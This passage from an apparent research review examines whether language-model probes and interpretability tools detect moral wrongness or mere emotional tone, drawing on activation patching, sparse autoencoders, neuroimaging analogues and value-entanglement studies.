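Matched controls don't remove word cues either. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the pain analysis with averages of fixed word vectors. These reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on the natural sentences, compared with 0.73 for a keyword baseline. They also reproduced the rise in the cosine with negative emotion. By the d′ formula in the section on harm probes, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of 1.6 between the classes, and the language models' median of 0.98 corresponds to 2.9, so fixed word vectors achieve more than half of the language models' separation.

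The pain directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in every language model, while fixed vectors separated the two only weakly (0.66 to 0.71). Tagliabue and colleagues found that the directions from natural and template sentences were more similar in the language models (a cosine of 0.61) than in fixed vectors (0.14 to 0.30).

### A brain signature of moral wrongness

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to read moral judgments from brain scans. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues scanned 151 people in four groups while they read short moral scenarios and rated, from 1 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was. They used the first group of 64 people to find a pattern of brain activity that predicts the ratings. This pattern resembles a probe that uses brain activity instead of hidden states.

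To test whether the signature was specific to wrongness, they compared it with two existing signatures, one for negative emotion and one for disgust, which other researchers had derived from people looking at pictures. The table gives the correlations between each signature's predictions and people's ratings.

| Ratings predicted | Wrongness signature | Negative-emotion signature | Disgust signature |
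|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness, first group (64 people) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Wrongness, second group (30) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Wrongness, third group (27) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Wrongness, fourth group (30) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unpleasantness of pictures (61) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Disgust at pictures (30) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The wrongness signature barely predicted people's ratings of unpleasant or disgusting pictures, so it does not detect unpleasantness in general. But the wrongness ratings came from people reading text, so a signature that detected only the unpleasantness of written scenarios might also fail on pictures. Unpleasant written scenarios in which nobody does wrong would be a better control.

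The negative-emotion signature partly predicted wrongness, and did better when the scenarios differed more. In the first group, it distinguished scenarios rated 1 from those rated 4 with 95% accuracy, almost as well as the wrongness signature (98%). For ratings of 2 and 3, its accuracy fell to 78%, while the wrongness signature's was 100%. A moral probe tested only on murder and kindness may have the same weakness, because tone is almost enough to tell such extremes apart.

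*Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* compared moral violations with equally disgusting non-moral scenarios and found little brain activity specific to the moral ones. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between moral and neutral scenarios may come from emotion. The result doesn't directly contradict Hopp and colleagues, because a pattern spread across the brain can contain information even if few individual regions become more active.

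### Can wrongness and unpleasantness be separated?

A possible objection to this design is that harm is part of what makes many acts wrong. Torture is wrong largely because it hurts, so removing every difference in unpleasantness between paired sentences may also remove some of the difference in wrongness.

Wrongness and unpleasantness are different properties, since some wrongs are harmless and some harms are justified. If a nurse reads a patient's diary and the patient never finds out, it is hard to say whom she harmed, but most people would still think she did wrong. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg causes great pain and does nothing wrong. However, not every wrong has a pleasant version. A writer can describe torture in cheerful language, but the victim still suffers. For acts like this, researchers can vary the tone of the wording but not the suffering itself.

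Even carefully written sentences don't completely separate wrong from unpleasant. *Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2013) varied wrongness and physical disgust independently in 224 short statements about people's behaviour. At a party, for example, someone drinks blood (wrong and disgusting), drinks urine (only disgusting), steals money (only wrong) or drinks water (neither). When 59 people rated the statements, most answers fitted the intended categories. But compared with the neutral acts, more people called the merely disgusting acts immoral and the merely wrong acts disgusting.

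Pleasantness ratings also depend on what raters are asked. Raters who are asked how a sentence makes them feel will rate the diary sentences as less pleasant because they disapprove of the nurse, while raters who are asked how pleasant the situation is for the people in it can rate an undetected wrong as pleasant. Collecting both ratings would show how much of the unpleasantness comes from disapproval.

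Harmless wrongs also tend to be less serious than harmful ones, so the pleasant wrongs in a dataset may have lower wrongness ratings than the unpleasant wrongs. Researchers can allow for this by fitting the probe's scores to both ratings:

score = constant + α · (wrongness rating) + β · (tone rating)

Here α is the effect of wrongness at a given tone. The study can estimate it even if the ratings are correlated, but a correlation of r multiplies the number of sentences needed by 1/(1 − r²). At the correlation of 0.43 that Xie and colleagues found for single words, the study would need 1.2 times as many sentences. It would need 2.8 times as many at 0.8 and about ten times as many at 0.95.

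## Moral wrongness against other kinds of bad

A probe can pass every test for tone and still not detect moral wrongness specifically. Forgetting to check the tent before a camping trip is unwise and avoiding the host at a party is rude, but few people would call either immoral. If a model represents all these kinds of bad in the same way, a probe fitted to right and wrong acts will also flag unwise and rude ones.

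Liga and colleagues studied moral judgment in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. They used prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model can continue with "justified" or "wrong", and looked for the parts of the model that change this answer. Such a part might respond to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". If it responds to moral content, it should matter more for theft than for bad manners. If it responds to judgment in general, it should matter equally for both, and if it responds to the word, it should stop mattering when the word is missing.

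### Finding the parts that change a moral answer

The team tested attention heads most thoroughly. These are components of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Llama-3.2-1B has 512 of them.

To measure what a head contributes, the researchers used a method called activation patching. They took two versions of a phrase, such as "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child", and recorded the output of every head for the better version. Then they ran the worse version, but replaced the output of one head with its output from the better version. They measured the model's answer as

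score = probability of positive words − probability of negative words

where the positive words include "acceptable" and "right" and the negative ones "unacceptable" and "wrong". The change in the score is the effect of that head. Without any patching, the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one is the gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

The first search used 73 moral pairs and 32 control pairs on other topics, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In each model, the team selected the ten heads with the largest effects on the moral pairs compared with the control pairs, and many studies would call these moral heads.

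### Three errors that make a head look moral

Comparing raw effects exaggerates how specific a head is. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the control pairs, and they can hardly all be moral heads. Patching simply changed the score more on the moral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average, so nearly every head passed the test. The team therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

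share of a head = |effect of the head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

This reduced the apparent selectivity of the model's top head for moral pairs from 4.6 times to 2.4 times. In Qwen2.5-3B, where patching had almost no effect on the control pairs, the selectivity fell from 87 times to 3.8 times.

Unmatched prompts cause a second error. Besides lacking the word "morally", the control prompts used different answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". In a pilot study, the team compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about non-moral norms that had the same ending and the same answer words. The average raw effect on the moral pairs was only 1.03 times the effect on the non-moral pairs, so moral content could not have caused the factor of 2.25.

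A third error is to test a head on the same pairs used to select it. Suppose that none of the 512 heads responds more strongly to moral pairs, and that the measured differences are normally distributed noise around zero. The top ten would still average about 2.4 standard deviations above zero, and only a test on new pairs would show that they are no different from the rest. Probing studies make a milder version of this error when they choose the best layer by its accuracy on the test texts.

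### New pairs for five standards

To avoid these errors, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs and had five people rate 242 of them without knowing which category each pair belonged to. For each pair, the raters chose the better version, said whether the difference involved a judgment of anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each of five standards. The study kept the 227 pairs for which at least four of the five raters agreed with the intended better version and the intended kind of standard.

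| Category | Pairs kept | Better version | Replacement in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | *Comforting* a crying child at the playground | Mocking |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | 37 | *Inspecting* the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | *Greeting* the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | 24 | *Trimming* the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking |
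| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | *Verifying* a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting |
| Descriptive (no conduct judged) | 40 | The harvest after a season of *steady rain* | severe drought |

The raters gave the moral pairs an average morality rating of 2.8 and the 107 pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. The two versions of each pair have the same number of tokens, and the moral pairs use the same sentence patterns as the pairs about other norms.

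Every prompt began with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, because a model would otherwise rarely continue with a verdict. The phrase came next, followed by "is morally" or, without the cue word, just "is". The team wrote down its hypotheses, and what each possible result would mean, before running any model on the new pairs.

The pairs don't control for emotional tone. "Mocking" is a less pleasant word than "comforting", and "hacking" is less pleasant than "trimming". The study can therefore separate moral judgment from other judgments, but it can't separate judgment from tone.

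### The same heads for theft and bad manners

The ten selected heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The table gives the ratio of the two shares, averaged over the 14 models.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs against other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other norms against things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
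| Other norms against luck befalling a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Luck befalling a person against things | 1.08 | 1.22 |

The 97.5% confidence intervals for the top row are 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96. Both lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful preference. Without the cue word, the heads still had four to five times the share that ten random heads had, so they don't depend on that word either.

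Selecting new heads didn't change the result. Ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a ratio of 1.04 on the other half when the prompt contained "morally". Heads chosen on pairs about other norms favoured their own category by 1.01.

The models also depend on these heads. When the team replaced their output with its average, the gap on moral pairs shrank by 23% with the cue word and 18% without it. On pairs about other norms, it shrank by 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced the gap by only about 1%. The effect also appeared on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, where removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

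The evidence is weaker when the models don't answer with an evaluative word. When they had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", only about half of the models showed a larger drop in preference from removing the heads than from removing any of the random sets.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the question of tone. After finding that the heads had a larger share on conduct than on things, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Nobody's conduct is at issue. Without the cue word, the heads had exactly the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. With it, the luck pairs fell about halfway between norms and things. The difference between conduct and things therefore depends, at least in part, on whether the phrase is about a person. (Three language models, not people,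 checked the 58 luck pairs.)

Heads that respond the same way to losing a raffle and to rudeness can't be specific to norms. They could be tracking whether something is good or bad for someone, which is close to emotional tone.

### One direction for every verdict

Liga and colleagues also computed directions, which are closer to probes than attention heads are. They subtracted the mean activation for the worse versions from the mean for the better versions, using only pairs about non-moral norms. Adding this direction to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the layers made every verdict more favourable, whether the pair was moral, about another norm or about a thing. The effect appeared in all 14 models, with and without the cue word, and shifted the score by 40% to 240% of a pair's gap.

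The direction from moral pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction from pairs about other norms. A difference-in-means probe trained on right and wrong acts would therefore have nearly the same direction as one trained on norms about tents, hedges and party guests. The direction also makes the model judge a harvest more favourably, so it may represent tone.

The team also computed a direction for moral relevance by subtracting the average for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases, whether the conduct was good or bad. Adding this direction made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter when asked. But when the prompt did not mention morality, it also lowered the model's verdict on every kind of pair. This is probably because even the acceptable versions of moral pairs often mention harm, as in stealing medicine for a dying child,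 and the models treat their words as more negative than those in other pairs. If so, a relevance direction includes unpleasantness even when the comparison texts also describe conduct that people judge.

### Features that detect the word "morally"

Researchers often look for moral concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's hidden states as weighted sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector is called a feature, and its weight for a given text is its activation. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

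Liga and colleagues used 14 such dictionaries, covering seven of their models. In the first search, they found between 37 and 222 features per dictionary that separated moral from neutral prompts. To find out what these features detect, they swapped the endings of the prompts they gave Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the average activation of 91 of these features.

| Content of the phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
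|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The two effects are calculated in the same way as for the diary sentences. Changing the last word changes the activation by 0.119 on average, and changing the content changes it by 0.030, so the last word has about four times as large an effect.

The new pairs confirmed this in every dictionary. When "morally" ended the prompt, non-moral phrases, such as ones about a harvest, reached 70% to 99% of the activation of moral phrases. Removing the word from moral phrases cut their activation to 1% to 33% of its previous level. In place of "morally", "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, so these features mainly detect a moral word at the last position. A probe on the last token can also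 detect the word instead of the moral content if only the moral texts end in such a word.

The team then searched the new pairs for features that distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms. Any two groups of sentences differ in some features, so for comparison the team also counted those that distinguish some non-moral norms from others, for example prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, the moral distinction had more features in 12 of the 14 dictionaries. Without the word, this was true in only three.

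The cue word "morally" may bring out something specifically moral, or it may suit moral phrases better. With it, the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other norms and 0.37 for things. Without it, the medians were almost equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. There is some evidence that other cues work the same way, since "socially" set the etiquette pairs apart in five dictionaries, while "morally" did so in none.

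These dictionaries are a poor tool for studying small differences between sentences. If d is the difference between the hidden states of the two versions of a pair, and d̂ the same difference after reconstruction, the share that the dictionary captures is

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that reconstructs both versions identically scores 0. A negative score means that the reconstructed difference is further from the true difference than no difference would be. With the cue word, the average was negative in 13 of the 14 dictionaries and 0.38 in the other. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. A dictionary can therefore lack a clear feature for wrongness even if the hidden states represent it well.

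### Information that is specifically moral

The models can nevertheless distinguish moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words like "morality", "manners" and "evidence". The most probable standard matched the raters' choice for 81% to 92% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

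The smaller models represent this information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The team applied a Jacobian lens to the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens uses the hidden state at each layer to estimate which words the model is about to produce. For prompts that ended in "is", the estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

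This information has a small effect on the verdict. Removing the direction for moral words, or swapping it with the direction for another standard, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and the gap on other pairs by less or not at all. The direction came from the lens, not from the pairs, so selection can't explain the result.

However, moral pairs also differ from the others in topic, which a classifier might detect instead. To test this, the team wrote 23 pairs of "twins" that differ only in who is at risk. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained only on the main pairs picked out the moral twin in 90% of cases (about 21 of 23).

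The general topic can't explain this result, because both twins are about seatbelts. But the moral twin mentions another person, and a classifier could have learned that cue from the main pairs. The cue would be imperfect there, since etiquette pairs also mention other people, such as the host of a party. A word-count baseline on the twins would show how much of the result this cue could explain.

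The verdicts depend less clearly on the moral standard. The gap was larger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. In four Llama models, the researchers had found neurons (single units within a layer) whose removal reduced the gap on moral pairs by 5% to 9% and had almost no effect on other pairs. But on the twins, removing these neurons weakened the moral and prudential verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the situation, such as an unfastened seatbelt, regardless of who is at risk.

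Reading the standard from part of a model doesn't show that this part uses it. A linear classifier identified the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten selected heads, although those heads accounted for the same share of the effect for every standard. It did equally well on ten random heads.

### Combining the verdict with the standard

These results suggest that the models represent whether something is bad largely separately from whether it is a moral matter. A probe for moral wrongness has to detect when something is both. Let v be +1 for bad and −1 for good, let r be +1 for a moral matter and −1 for any other, and suppose a linear probe can read each.

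| Phrase | v | r | Score v | Score v + r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Comforting a crying child | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Forgetting the tent | +1 | −1 | +1 (error) | −1 |
| Inspecting the tent | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If a positive score means "wrong", a probe that uses only v misclassifies the forgotten tent as wrong, while one that adds r classifies all four phrases correctly. But a probe trained only on right and wrong acts gains nothing from using r, because r is +1 in every training example. For the probe to learn to use r, the training data must also include unwise, rude and badly made things labelled "permissible".

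### Moral foundations against social norms

Yu and colleagues also used non-moral norms as a control, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had more than 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and about as many for breaches of convention. They scored the labelled Reddit posts along the directions that contrast each foundation with the breaches of convention.

In all seven models without instruction tuning, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher than the comparison posts. The differences were modest. The AUC was above 0.55 in all 35 cases, and the median across models ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority.

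The 35 positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. For each model and foundation, the team considered only layers where the moral posts scored higher, then reported the layer with the largest difference on those same posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, compared with 4% after instruction tuning. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and measuring the difference on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

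It is also unclear whether the posts test morality against convention, because Yu and colleagues call the comparison posts "Social Norm" in some places and "non-moral" in others. If the comparison posts are simply non-moral, the test measures moral relevance in general, even though the directions come from a contrast with breaches of convention.

The team checked the scenarios for tone with VADER, a tool that scores sentiment from −1 to 1 using a word list. Average scores were −0.19 for authority, +0.21 for loyalty and +0.01 for social norms, with the other three foundations between −0.07 and +0.04. The team concludes that a single negative direction is unlikely to explain all the foundations. This is reasonable, but tone could still affect individual directions. Relative to the spread of scores within categories, authority is about 1.0 standard deviation more negative than social norms,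 and loyalty about 0.8 more positive. Both differences are larger than the typical separation of the Reddit posts, which was 0.39 standard deviations for authority and 0.24 for loyalty. Tone can't easily explain the result for sanctity, because its scenarios were almost neutral and it still had the largest separation in any model (0.71).

### When morality affects ratings of grammar and price

If a model uses a shared representation for different kinds of good and bad, its judgments of one kind might affect its judgments of another. For the sentences with varying grammar in *Value Entanglement*, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 for people.

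A second set of sentences varied the price of an irrelevant object. In one, the narrator donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Models had to rate the object's value. The table shows how the models' grammar and price ratings correlate with morality and with the property each was meant to measure, with price on a logarithmic scale.

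| Model | Grammar rating: with morality | Grammar rating: with human grammar ratings | Price rating: with morality | Price rating: with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

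OLMo's price ratings depended far more on what the narrator did than on what the object cost. The large closed models didn't have this problem. Among the models tested, size made little difference, and models of the same family tended to give similar results.

The influence went in one direction only, as bad grammar did not make the model rate an act as worse. Qwen2.5-7B's morality ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's morality ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings. The model's own morality and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40 when the researchers chose versions that it found equally predictable at every level of grammar, so the fact that immoral and ungrammatical sentences may both be unusual doesn't explain the result.

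Hidden states had the same pattern. The researchers computed a morality direction from 48 very good and 48 very bad acts, and computed directions for grammar and price similarly. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. The morality of a sentence affected its position along the grammar direction, but its grammar did not significantly affect its position along the morality direction. Positions along the price and morality directions correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17, and one fixed component for "good" could not produce both signs.

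Reversing the morality direction in the hidden states improved the other ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. The researchers take this as evidence that moral information had interfered with the ratings, but the mechanism is less clear. If the price rating were price plus some multiple of morality, reversing morality would flip the sign of the morality term and leave the correlation with price unchanged. The intervention must have done something else, such as weakening the influence of morality in later layers.

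These results don't show that moral directions detect tone. The good acts in the study are also heart-warming and the bad ones upsetting, so either morality or tone could be affecting the grammar and price ratings.

A one-way influence doesn't require a one-way overlap between directions. Suppose the hidden state of a sentence is

h = y·a + g·q

where y is +1 or −1 for morality, g is +1 or −1 for grammar, and the two are uncorrelated. The positions of the sentence along the two directions are proportional to

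morality: y·|a|² + g·(a·q)

grammar: g·|q|² + y·(a·q)

The overlap a·q is the same in both positions, but the property with the longer vector distorts the other's position more. If a has length 3, q has length 1 and their cosine is 0.3, the morality position is 9y + 0.9g and the grammar position is g + 0.9y. The morality position then correlates with grammar at only 0.10, while the grammar position correlates with morality at 0.67. By the same arithmetic, if hidden states vary more with tone than with wrongness, tone will distort a moral probe more than wrongness distorts a sentiment probe.
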